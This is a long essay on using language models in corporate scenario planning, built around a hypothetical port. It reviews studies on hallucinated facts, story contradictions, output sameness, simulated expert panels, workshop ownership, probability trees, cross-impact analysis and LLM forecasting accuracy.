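When a language model writes a scenario, it can reasonably invent future events, because scenarios are fiction and, as the OECD's staff remind users, unbelievable things happen all the time. But invented facts about the present can mislead planners. If a draft of *The Rival Quay* wrongly says that the neighbouring port has already deepened its channel, the planners may prepare for competition years too early.

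The remedy is to separate the two. Every statement about the present should come with a passage from a source, and someone should check the passage against that source. This is practical for a pen-picture with a dozen such statements but much harder for a simulated panel, whose experts may draw on the model's own knowledge as well as the shared background material. One expert could support a score with a false statement, and the other four might accept it because the same model writes their replies. The survey, however, records people's concerns and doesn't measure how often invented facts remain in a finished scenario.

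### Stories that contradict themselves

Abdelwahed and colleagues object that scenarios written by language models read smoothly but are often inconsistent. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in fiction. They gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, then had another model, o4-mini, find contradictory passages and quote them as evidence. GPT-5 made 0.113 errors per 10,000 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro made 0.305 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.520. The weakest model made more than three. Errors of factual detail and timing were the most common.

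At these rates, a 500-word pen-picture by Claude Sonnet 4.5 would contain a contradiction about once in 38 drafts, and one by GPT-5 about once in 177. Newer models have since replaced all three. The estimate assumes, perhaps wrongly, that errors are as frequent per word in short texts as in long ones. *Lost in Stories* found that errors increase roughly in proportion to length, but *ConWriter* (2026) reports that some models make fewer errors per word in 12,000-word stories than in 3,000-word ones. The checking model may also have missed some contradictions. Even so, contradictions seem to be a minor problem for pen-pictures and a more serious one for long narratives or a 250,000-word workshop.

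Asking a model whether its story makes sense is a weak safeguard. de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, gave language models pairs of coherent and incoherent stories. The models' internal activity reliably distinguished the two, but their ratings did not separate them well, however the researchers worded the question. Models that reason step by step had the same problem. A more specific check should work better. Li and colleagues' program first extracts passages likely to conflict, then compares them in pairs. *ConWriter* checks text during writing by keeping a record of the story so far, validating new text and repairing errors.

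These checks look for slips such as a character whose name changes. A planner worries more about drivers that don't fit together, such as closed borders and a crowded quay. To avoid these mismatches, the port could use a cross-impact matrix or a list of forbidden combinations to choose the drivers' states, and have the language model write only the story.

### Sameness across drafts

A set of scenarios is of little use if they are all versions of one idea. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Different models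 also gave similar answers, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, so using several models may add less variety than planners expect.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

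Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The other metaphors were varied but rare, and most appeared only in answers that offered several at once. If the same is true of scenarios, a planner who asks for one story will usually get the conventional one, which doesn't meet the standard that scenarios should be challenging. Asking for twenty possible causes of a trade collapse and developing an unusual one should work better.

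Rewording the request increases variety less than it first appears to. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery made the answers much more varied by the study's measures and the most common idea less dominant. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance. Changing the language does not easily avoid the problem either, since *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found the same tendency in 23 models across 13 languages. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites evidence that models reuse plot elements across stories and that formatting templates reduce variety. The fill-in prompts that make drafting quick may therefore call for some caution.

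A stronger remedy is to decide how the scenarios will differ before the model writes anything. Four drafts based on different combinations of states must describe different futures, though all four may still rely on the same kind of hero or a last-minute technological rescue.

### Five names for one opinion?

The simulated panel's opinions are also too similar, because one model produces all five. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested how much playing a role changes a model's answers, using seven models from different companies and 100 questions about subjects such as religion, social norms and economic systems. A single sentence giving the model an occupation produced most of the gain in variety. Adding age, race and location did not consistently increase variety and sometimes reduced it. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect.

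Yao's results support giving the experts different roles and suggest that writing long biographies for them would be wasted effort. Yao also found that separate answers, interviews and group discussions produced largely different opinions, so planners could use all three. But Yao measured how many views the models expressed, and a wide range of views can still leave out the correct one.

The evidence is less favourable when the simulated experts have to make a definite judgement. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used six models to label remarks in tutoring sessions. In a preliminary test, agreement between the labels depended more on the model than on the expert it was playing. Choosing a score from −3 to +3 is probably closer to labelling a remark than to giving an opinion about religion. If so, five experts played by Gemini may amount to little more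 than one opinion from Gemini. The random shocks can't correct for this, because they vary the scores around a shared estimate that may be wrong.

Ross and Ross suggest using a different model for each expert. An experiment by He and colleagues offers a way to involve real experts without asking them for all 1,890 scores. The researchers looked for remarks that the six models labelled differently, asked human experts to label some of them and explain their choices, and used the explanations to revise the labelling rules. With the new rules, the models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for rules that the experts had developed over six months.

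Planners could have several models fill in the matrix and send the experts only the scores that differ most between models. The experts would then spend their time on the scores that are visibly uncertain. But they would never see a score that every model gets wrong in the same way, and the similarity that Jiang and colleagues found between models suggests that such errors could be common.

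## The case that people should build the scenarios themselves

Sending experts only the disputed scores would save them a lot of time, but supporters of the workshop think it would also remove the part of the exercise that helps the experts most. They think the discussion that settles a score matters more than the score, because it may change how participants see their organisation's situation. If a computer replaces the discussion, participants receive a set of scenarios but miss what they would have learned by building them.

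### Changing managers' minds

Wack complained that some scenarios present managers with "raw uncertainties" and give them no basis for judgement. According to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer*, a summary of his ideas, he thought that even well-structured scenarios help only when they change managers' assumptions about how the world works and make them rearrange their mental models. A report can meet all five standards for scenarios and still fail to do this. *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, repeats Wack's description of material that never takes hold in an organisation as "like water on a stone".

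Kees van der Heijden, another former Shell planner, concluded that managers need to help develop the scenarios. One reason is that arguing brings out unstated assumptions. Suppose the port's harbour director assumes that the neighbouring port can't afford to deepen its channel. In a workshop, the director would have to defend this to a finance manager who knows how much the neighbour could borrow. A cross-impact matrix would record the director's belief as a number, without the reason for it. If everyone at the port shared the belief, nobody would list the neighbouring port as a driver.

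The other reason is ownership. People tend to value what they have helped to make, which psychologists call the IKEA effect, and organisations often resist ideas from outside. Persson and colleagues cite research on both when they argue that decision-makers are unlikely to act on scenarios that don't feel like their own. A manager who helped to write *Home Waters* has also spent an afternoon working out what the port would do with berths that are too large, which a manager who only spent five minutes reading the finished page would not have done.

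This is a good argument, but owning the scenarios can also make people hold on to what they already believe, as with the NASA leaders who rejected their team's scenarios and wrote their own.

Shell's experience also fits the argument poorly, because Wack's team wrote the 1972 scenarios and presented them to managers. The method's most famous success therefore gives more support to the claim that scenarios must change minds than to the claim that managers must write them. A supporter of workshops could reply that managers' absence from the writing explains why no more than a third of Shell's decision centres acted. Nobody can settle the question now. Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art*, noted a lack of empirical research on Wack's contribution 25 years after his articles appeared, and turned to the conversations people have while they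 build scenarios.

People do not necessarily learn much from a workshop. *Futurescreening* (2015) summarises an article on Wack in which Thomas Chermack and Laura Coons tell managers to be wary of consultants who sell a group process that ends in a set of scenarios. They write that two days in a meeting room are no substitute for deep thinking.

The group may also fail to share what it learns with the rest of the company. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026) describes senior managers at an American transport company who had spirited discussions about the future of electric trucks but were then reluctant to present their scenarios to the top executives. One engineer explained that they were trained to argue from evidence and data, and that the scenarios might come across as fiction. According to strategy+business, most companies that create scenarios find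 it hard to use them to make real decisions.

### What the workshop leaves to software

Rafael Ramírez, who directs a foresight centre at Oxford's business school, would leave the arguing to people and have a language model do much of the work before and after it. In *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios*, Ramírez, Lang and colleagues (2026) start from what they call the ghost scenario, the future that an organisation's present strategy takes for granted, often without anyone having written it down. The port's might be that trade keeps growing, ships keep getting bigger and no neighbour builds a deep-water terminal. The planners choose the few assumptions that matter most to the decision-makers, then write scenarios that challenge those assumptions.

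Unum, a British provider of employee benefits, went through the process in early 2025. Its strategy team identified the ghost scenario by surveying and interviewing the company's executives, who mostly expected current trends to continue, with moderate disruption to jobs from AI. The team sorted the assumptions into 15 topics and used language models to find sources on each. In one prompt, they asked for compelling arguments for and against an assumption, with links to supporting research. Team members then read the original documents themselves, because they treated the models' output as raw material.

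In February, specialists from across the company spent a day in a workshop with outside consultants and a former executive of a close competitor. Small groups received cards with opposite outcomes, such as AI creating skilled jobs and AI displacing workers, and mapped a sequence of events that could lead to a given set of outcomes by 2040. Unum's strategy ran only to 2030, and the later date encouraged people to think more widely. After the workshop, the strategy team refined three alternatives to the ghost scenario. A language model turned all four into narratives about life in Britain in 2040, and the team also used AI to make three-minute videos. The executives saw the set in March, two months after the project began.

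Fazer, a Finnish food company, first asked questions such as what it would do if sales volumes fell by more than 10%. Its planners found these too focused on the company itself, so they switched to the ghost scenario and listed 15 assumptions, many about raw material supplies. Twenty senior staff worked on eight of the assumptions for two days. In one of the resulting scenarios, measures against climate change fail and the crops Fazer depends on suffer badly. Until then the team had treated climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions. Wack wanted this kind of change in thinking, although the account comes from an article that a Fazer director helped to write.

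Ramírez and colleagues call their approach "AI-in-the-loop", in which people do the reasoning and bring in the model where it helps. The more familiar "human-in-the-loop" puts a person inside a process that the machine mostly runs. However, the Unum case supports the ownership argument less well than it first appears to. The executives who would decide on the strategy supplied the assumptions, but other people built the scenarios. The executives watched the results on video, and Ramírez and colleagues report that the videos prompted meaningful discussion. If so, it may be enough for a scenario to challenge something its audience believes, even if the audience didn't write it.

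### Hours, money and numbers of scenarios

In a mid-2025 survey by the OECD and World Economic Forum, two-thirds of the 167 experts, who came from 55 countries, used AI in their work. The organisers found them through their own professional networks and the Dubai Future Foundation's. Of those who used AI, 69% used it to analyse or group trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% to scan for early signs of change. So only about 42% of all the experts were using AI to develop scenarios.

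Two cases show in more detail what changes. *Artificial intelligence in strategic foresight* (July 2026), by René Rohrbeck, Stephan Szuppa and Julia Schmidt, follows the yearly search for important trends at Siemens Professional Education, the German company's training arm. It compares the 2023 cycle, which people did without AI, with the 2025 cycle, in which they used it. The other case is the Australian state government's pilot project that Picavet and colleagues studied. QUT, the researchers' own university, gives the headline results in *Outsmarting uncertainty*.

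| Source | Reported change | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ramírez and colleagues | Half the time at Fazer, and 40% less at Unum, to produce narratives and videos | Estimates by the article's four authors, one from each company and two from Oxford |
| Rohrbeck and colleagues | Drafting one trend profile took 1.25 hours instead of 3.5; the whole cycle took as long as before | Effort logs, project documents, interviews and two focus groups; Szuppa works at Siemens |
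| QUT | Staff hours down 60 to 70%, costs down about 60%, eight scenarios instead of four | Before-and-after figures with no account of how anyone measured them |
| OECD and World Economic Forum | Work about 10 to 15% faster where AI only helps with research and analysis | Survey of practitioners, who mostly use AI in this way |

The Siemens figures are the least dramatic of these but the most trustworthy, because they come partly from time logs. Routine work in the scanning and analysis stages roughly halved, but the cycle took as long as before because Siemens ties it to its annual planning calendar and nobody had tried to shorten it. Spending on outside advice and software rose moderately.

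People at Siemens used AI to analyse 16 outside reports instead of 3, but their long list of trends grew by only about a fifth, from 73 to 87. They also prioritised eight initiatives instead of four, which could mean that they found more good ideas or that they had become worse at rejecting weak ones. Participants gave some support to the second explanation, saying that wider coverage made it harder to set priorities because everything began to look relevant.

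People chose every source before AI processed it, and they set the scope of the exercise without AI. When practitioners rated AI's value at each stage out of 5, scope scored lowest at 1.9 and scanning highest at 4.2. The largest change in procedure was that in 2025 the team had AI propose initiatives before the interviews, then asked 57 experts to challenge them. Previously, initiatives were proposed after the interviews. The new order gives experts specific proposals to challenge, but it could also anchor them to AI's suggestions, and comparing the two cycles cannot show which effect was stronger.

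Some of the best evidence for the workshop's supporters also came from Siemens staff, who did not accept AI's output as a legitimate basis for decisions until experts had debated it. One participant thought speed was worthless if people didn't trust the results or feel involved. But these exercises produced trend profiles and initiatives, and reading a profile of one trend takes less imagination than reading a scenario.

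The Australian figures are much larger and harder to interpret. QUT attributes the lower cost partly to using fewer outside consultants, so the saving depends on what those consultants would have charged. It also depends on whether the 60% refers to the whole project or to each scenario. With twice as many scenarios, a 60% saving on the whole project would mean each scenario cost 80% less, while a 60% saving on each scenario would mean the whole project cost only 20% less. QUT also reports a 95.2% reduction in the manual work of extracting material from documents, because software merged passages with the same meaning, but that figure covers one task, not the whole project.

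Eight scenarios are not obviously better than four, since Wack found even six too many for Shell's managers. A larger number helps if planners use it as a pool to choose from, but someone still has to make the choice.

The estimates for Fazer and Unum cover only the narratives and videos, not the interviews and workshops. They also include savings on the videos, which Ramírez and colleagues say neither company would have made without AI.

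### Ownership when a machine does the writing

Persson and colleagues tested the ownership argument more directly. They held a full-day workshop on the future of the recycling system in Borås, Sweden, with ten managers from the municipal energy and environmental company. The managers split into two groups. Each group read and discussed a scenario that the researchers had made with ChatGPT, then chose one direction for each of seven themes, such as who would be responsible for waste and whether energy would be cheap. A facilitator turned the choices into a prompt, and ChatGPT drafted a scenario for each group while the managers attended a presentation. The groups then discussed what each draft would mean for the company.

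Six of the ten managers answered a survey that the researchers sent out in the following weeks. Five of the six agreed that taking an active part in creating a scenario had made them feel it was theirs, and one was neutral, for an average of about 3.8 out of 5. On average, they rated ChatGPT's contribution higher (4.3) than the clarity of the method (3.5).

It is encouraging that people could feel ownership of text they had not seen anyone write, but the evidence is thin. The item combines the feeling and its cause in one statement, so a manager who felt ownership for another reason could not say so. Persson and colleagues had no comparison group that wrote its scenarios by hand or received them complete. Ownership also didn't require a good memory of the scenarios, since one manager who agreed with the statement remembered them "A bit, but not much".

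The managers did not seem blindly attached to their own work, since only three of the six thought a scenario they had worked with captured the future best. They remembered the scenarios they had made slightly better than the others, with average ratings of 3.8 and 3.4, but there were too few answers to establish a difference.

ChatGPT had presented one or more of the trends as good news, but some of the managers considered them bad. In the discussion, this difference started an argument about what the trends meant, which is the kind of exchange a workshop is supposed to produce. Through it, the managers discovered a disagreement they had not noticed when they chose the trends.

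Persson and colleagues concede that participants still could not see how their ideas were turned into scenarios. The participants gave their ideas to ChatGPT, whereas in an ordinary project they would have given them to a consultant. Since participants choose the inputs and discuss the results either way, the sense of ownership they reported may have little to do with who or what wrote the scenarios.

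### The reply from the defenders of automation

None of these cases can show whether the participants learned less than they would have without AI. To find out, researchers would have to record managers' beliefs about the future, have some managers build scenarios and others receive them, and then see whose beliefs changed. The Siemens study compares two years of the same process, and its researchers are careful not to attribute every difference to AI. The Borås survey took place only after the workshop. Hours and costs are easier to count than changed assumptions, so an organisation could record savings without noticing that its managers had learned less.

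Some losses would also take years to appear, so two cycles at Siemens are too few to reveal them. The OECD and World Economic Forum warn of "deskilling", in which planners come to rely on tools with significant limitations and lose their own expertise. A planner who has never built a scenario from scratch may be poor at spotting what the software missed.

Defenders of automation can reply that the workshop's supporters have not measured the learning either. They can add that, for many organisations, the fair comparison is with having no scenarios at all. George Shinkle, a professor at UNSW Business School in Sydney, makes this case in UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI*. A process that used to need a two-day meeting away from the office can now start with a 20-minute conversation with an AI system. Executives could spend the time they save deciding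 how to respond, which Mitchell's ten-hour workshop mostly leaves out.

Wider access does not benefit everyone equally. In the survey, 93% of private-sector experts said they had the skills to use AI in foresight work, compared with 53% in the public sector. The experts were rating themselves, so the gap may partly reflect greater confidence in the private sector. But public bodies also face practical barriers, including rules that stop staff from giving confidential documents to outside AI systems.

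Shinkle also gives an example of managers acting on a future they did not imagine themselves. A medium-sized manufacturer had bland, business-as-usual scenarios for its supply chain. AI recast them as a worst case in which a geopolitical blockade lasted a year, which finally persuaded the executives to invest in local suppliers and more resilient digital systems. This is one anecdote from an advocate and, like the story of Shell, it can't prove much. Shinkle's co-author Patrick Sharry still wants people involved, and compares AI's output to rough clay. In Sharry's view, the value came from shaping it "with the people who have to live in those futures".

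The two sides are closer on this point than their slogans suggest. Ramírez lets a model draft the story, and Shinkle and Sharry want managers to test and adjust it. The workshop's supporters have most reason to protect the stage at which people state their assumptions and hear someone dispute them. People learn much less from typing up the result, and the managers in Borås don't seem to have missed doing it.

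Shinkle and colleagues also give managers a procedure for deciding how to respond to each scenario, developed over seven runs of an executive MBA course and more than a dozen consulting sessions. Managers rate each scenario from 1 to 5 on its probability, its effect on the current business, its urgency and how far it would disrupt the strategy. Many scenario planners would refuse to rate probability. Managers then add up the ratings, consider how much risk the organisation can bear and is willing to take, and choose one of five responses, ranging from immediate action to ignoring the scenario.

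## Should each branch carry a probability?

Shinkle and colleagues ask managers to rate probability, which takes a side in a dispute that goes back to the early 1970s. Software makers disagree too. IBM's program includes likelihood in the cost of each chain of events, while Polyscene does not use it.

Some planners want probabilities because they have to choose which futures to prepare for. A port that can afford only one terminal can't prepare equally well for four futures, so it has to give some of them more weight. Millett, who has run more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with software that calculates probabilities, argues that people favour some scenarios whether or not they admit it. Teams and executives tend to favour the ones they find most interesting, which often reflect company culture and wishful thinking. Asking for probabilities makes them consider likely futures they would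 rather ignore and give reasons that a colleague can dispute.

Treating four scenarios as equally likely also assigns probabilities, because it gives each a 25% chance. If the port's planners split *Home Waters* into two versions, the chance of closed trade and expensive fuel rises to 40%, although nothing in the world has changed. In Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023), Andrew Parker, a behavioural scientist at RAND, names a false sense of equal likelihood as one possible harm of scenarios.

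Wack, by contrast, reportedly called probability analysis "an enemy to thinking". Numbers look precise, and once a scenario is labelled "most likely", managers may plan for it alone, even if a less likely one could ruin them. Teams can also usually agree that a scenario is plausible, but they rarely agree on how probable it is. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) argues that somebody has to list the possibilities before assigning probabilities, and that the list comes from what people already know, so the exercise draws attention back to the familiar future.

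Robust decision making avoids the problem because its users don't have to agree on the odds. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems like climate change. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, take a milder position. They think treating plausibility and probability as an either/or choice has held the field back, and they want planners to try combining them, though they call their proposals tentative.

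### Putting numbers on a tree

In a probability tree, each fork shows what could happen next, and the branches leaving it have probabilities that add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path.

Suppose the port's planners consider two events that could happen in the next five years: tariffs close trade (A), and the port's largest shipping line leaves (B). An expert puts the probability of A at 0.4. The expert thinks the probability that the line leaves is 0.7 if trade closes, written P(B|A) = 0.7, and 0.2 if it doesn't.

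| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Trade closes, line leaves | 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Trade closes, line stays | 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Trade stays open, line leaves | 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Trade stays open, line stays | 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.48 |

The line leaves on two of the four paths, so

P(B) = P(A) P(B|A) + P(not A) P(B|not A) = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40

If the same expert had earlier given a probability of 0.6 that the line would leave, at least one of the four answers would have to change. Raising only the probability that the line leaves if trade is closed wouldn't be enough, because even a value of 1 would bring the overall probability of its leaving to just 0.52. The expert could reach 0.6 by raising the probability of closed trade from 0.4 to 0.8, or the probability that the line leaves while trade is open from 0.2 to about 0.53.

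The planners can't tell from the arithmetic which of the expert's answers was wrong, but they can use it to decide what to ask. Perhaps the expert was thinking of another reason for the line to leave, such as the rival's new terminal, which nobody had put on the tree. This is a good reason to give the branches probabilities even if nobody believes the final figure.

### Many events at once

A tree soon grows too large to draw, since ten events that may or may not happen produce 1,024 paths. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, two of Kahn's colleagues at RAND, devised cross-impact analysis to deal with this. It began as a game, and *The Use of Cross-Impact Matrices for Forecasting and Planning* (Rochberg, Gordon and Helmer, 1970) presented it as a planning method.

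Experts give each event an initial probability and judge how much it would raise or lower the probability of every other event. The program picks an event at random and draws a random number to determine whether it happens. If it does, the program adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events. The program repeats these steps until it has covered every event, which produces one scenario. It generates many scenarios this way, and, as *Cross-Impact Method* explains, the number that contain an event determines its final probability.

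The program can count an event twice if the expert's initial figure for another event already allows for it. In the port example, the 0.40 probability that the shipping line leaves includes the danger of tariffs. Suppose the program first determines whether the tariffs happen, then raises the 0.40 to 0.7 when they do and keeps it at 0.40 when they don't. The line then leaves in 52% of runs instead of 40%. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, set out the requirements a set of probabilities must meet and expressed misgivings about how analysts were using the method.

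SMIC, which the French futurist Michel Godet helped develop in the 1970s, automatically corrects contradictions in experts' probability estimates. The experts estimate how likely each event is, and how likely it would be if each of the other events did or did not happen. The program then looks for a consistent set of probabilities, one for each combination of events, that is as close as possible to the experts' answers, measured by squared differences.

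For the expert who said 0.6, a simplified version of the method keeps the probability of closed trade at 0.4 and makes the smallest squared changes to P(B) and to the probabilities of the two paths on which the line leaves. P(B) falls from 0.6 to 0.53, P(B|A) rises from 0.7 to 0.87, and P(B|not A) rises from 0.2 to 0.31. These numbers are consistent, but the expert gave none of them. A facilitator who asked about the contradiction might have learned about the rival's terminal, which the automatic correction hides.

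SMIC also collects too little information to determine the ranking it produces. Six events make 64 combinations, and 63 of their probabilities can vary freely. Answers about single events and pairs fix at most 21 quantities, so very different rankings can fit the same answers.

The Battelle Memorial Institute, an American research organisation, went furthest in selling this kind of analysis to planners. Its BASICS software, which Millett helped to develop, handled up to 24 drivers with two to four states each. Experts gave every state a starting probability, and the program used their cross-impact scores to raise each probability to 1 or lower it to 0. It then ranked the resulting scenarios by how often they occurred. Millett calls the results Bayesian, after the rule for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives, but the program receives no new evidence at this stage and only works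 out what the experts' first judgements imply.

A Bayesian network makes such revisions properly. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each driver has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' states. Ten drivers with three states each would normally need 59,048 separate probabilities, but 152 are enough if no driver has more than two direct causes. Planners can also use the network to work backwards from an event to its likely causes. If the port's shipping line leaves before anyone knows about the tariffs, the probability that trade will close rises from 0.4 to 0.28 / 0.40, or 0.7. Planners can thus calculate how much an early sign should change their probabilities.

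The arrows can't form a loop, so a network can't directly show trade promoting growth while growth promotes trade. To include both effects, planners have to split each driver by date, with trade in one year affecting growth in the next, and fill in more tables.

### Where the numbers come from

All these methods can turn guesses into consistent numbers, but how far we can trust them depends on the evidence behind them. Such evidence exists for some trees. *Scentree* (2026) is a free program that builds trees from historical data or from samples of a probability distribution. It generates a fan of possible paths, keeps the correlations between variables, and reduces the fan to a smaller representative tree. The port could use a similar program for next month's fuel prices, but it has no comparable record of tariff wars.

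*Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections* gives two conditions for combining scenarios into a forecast. The set has to cover the full uncertainty about the influential factors, and each scenario needs a stated likelihood. The port's two-by-two grid partly meets the first condition. It covers every combination of open or closed trade and cheap or expensive fuel, but it leaves out the rival port and interest rates. The pen-pictures fall far short of the condition, because each describes only one of the many ways its quadrant could come about. A probability of 20% may be reasonable for "trade closed and fuel expensive", but *Home Waters*, which adds two lost markets and a queue of small ships, is far less likely.

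Readers tend to miss this difference. Suppose *The Rival Quay* depends on five conditions, each with an 80% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

0.8⁵ = 0.33

A story made only of likely steps is therefore probably wrong. If the conditions depend on one another, the probability that all of them hold could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. Jackson and Lawton worked out bounds on the probability of such joint events and thought these bounds could replace random simulation.

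Each detail added to a story makes it less likely but can make it seem more likely, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Parker gives the example of a hot, urbanised future, which may seem more probable than either a hot future or an urbanised one. Good writing makes the error worse. If a planner adds a harbour director and a ten-year discount to *The Rival Quay*, the story becomes easier to remember even though it is now less probable.

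People still think about likelihood when scenarios leave out probabilities. In *Using scenarios to forecast outcomes of a refugee crisis* (2019), forty Turkish students wrote scenarios about the same refugee ban as in Dhami and colleagues' study. Nobody asked them for forecasts, but their first scenarios contained up to 17 forecasts each, of which 45% were accurate on average.

Replacing "probable" with "plausible" doesn't help much either. Derbyshire and colleagues asked people for extreme outcomes for either the coronavirus pandemic or the housing market in Britain. People asked for "probable" values and people asked for "plausible" ones gave similar answers, while a third group, asked for "surprising" values, gave more extreme ones. This weakens the claim that asking for plausible outcomes frees people from the habits of forecasting, though more extreme values aren't necessarily more useful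 to a planner.

### The fishery experiment

The best direct evidence for working without probabilities is *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, by Min Gong, Lempert, Parker and six others. The researchers asked people to recommend a fishery management strategy that would balance economic and environmental goals. The project plan describes a hypothetical fishery where participants set catch limits while scientists disagree about how much fishing it can sustain.

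The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of a computer tool. One presented the future as scenarios and the other as forecasts, and only the forecast version gave concrete likelihoods. Participants could explore the possible futures and build their own strategy from 79 combinations of policies. Eighteen of these had a relatively high expected value (the average result weighted by probability), and five of those 18 were also robust.

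The two groups explored the options in similar ways and were equally good at finding strategies with a high expected value. But people with the scenario version chose one of the five robust strategies significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases. Those with the forecast version were more likely to agree that they had pictured a single future and planned for it. Parker's account in Maven's Notebook doesn't give the number of participants or the size of these differences, so it is unclear how much the effect would matter in practice.

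The result supports Wack's fear that forecasts make people plan for one future. It also suggests that likelihoods were not needed to find good strategies, since the scenario group did just as well on expected value without them. But nobody in the experiment saw scenarios with probabilities, the format Millett recommends. The two versions differed both in how they presented the future and in whether they gave likelihoods, so either difference could have caused the effect.

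The task also favored robust strategies. All five were among the 18 with high expected values, so participants gave up little expected value by choosing one. Real planners often have to give up some profit for safety, and then they need to know whether the probability of the danger is closer to 2% or 40%.

### What AI forecasting changes

When Wack and Wilson disagreed about assigning probabilities to scenarios, most of those probabilities could come only from an expert's intuition. Language models can now estimate the probabilities of thousands of events with little effort and revise them as news arrives. In some tests, they also predict near-term events more accurately than experienced people do.

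*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports a tournament in which large language models predicted which of two technology projects would raise more money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. The 30 American projects had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money, so nobody yet knew the totals. The models read anonymous summaries of about 500 words, and each model compared every pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons.

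The researchers gave the same task to 346 managers, who made three comparisons each, and combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on paper, without AI, while on camera. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no better than chance. The last column shows how much the five highest-ranked projects raised, as a share of what the actual top five raised.

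| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Money captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |

The managers ranked most projects badly but spotted the big winners about as well as the leading models. The totals ran from $10 to almost $482,000, so a few projects determined the score for spotting winners. Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. In a second sample of 26 projects, the models' correlations were somewhat lower, but the GPT-5 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro were again among the best. Thirty projects are too few to separate forecasters of similar skill. Even the gap between Gemini and the best investor falls just short of the usual standard for significance, though the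 evidence that the managers' overall ranking was poor is much stronger.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, propose applying this skill to scenarios. A model would generate connected sequences of events and estimate their probabilities, and users would search the resulting tree for better futures and the actions that lead to them. For the port, a program could recalculate every branch overnight after a new tariff. They don't report testing such a tree, and the tournament didn't test one either, because picking the more successful of two projects doesn't require a probability.

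A tree also needs many linked probabilities, and language models are bad at keeping these consistent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about future stock returns and calculated how much a gambler could win for certain by betting against their answers. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 for the combined range. The correct sum is 0.7833, so a gambler could guarantee a profit of about 1.1% of the total stake. Contradictions increased when questions linked several days or two stocks, and the branches of a tree involve similar links. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase contradictions tenfold, so probabilities based on a vivid scenario description may be unreliable.

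Planners can prevent contradictions by having the model estimate only the probabilities at each fork and calculating all the others from them. However, this also removes contradictions that could have warned them of inaccurate forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar found that the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is also perfectly consistent.

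### Twenty years ahead

Skill at short-term questions may not carry over to a branch that ends in 2046. Forecasts about Kickstarter campaigns can be checked within weeks, so forecasters can learn from many results. A researcher needs about 64 independent outcomes to test whether events that a model rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time, with a standard error of five percentage points. Nobody can yet collect those outcomes for twenty-year forecasts made by a model that came out last year. Lee and colleagues call for research on how accuracy differs between short and long horizons.

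Small errors in the probability of each step also compound along a path. If each of five steps has an 80% chance, the whole path has a 33% chance. If the true figure for each step is 70%, the path's chance falls to 17%, and if it is 90%, the path's chance rises to 59%, more than three times as high as at 70%.

Past patterns can also become a poor guide when the world changes. Csaszar and colleagues note that training data may be less informative for longer horizons and more novel situations, and that their tournament left out competitors who react to one another. At the port, the rival may cancel its terminal because the port has announced one. A forecast of tariffs could also prove wrong because the warning led governments to settle.

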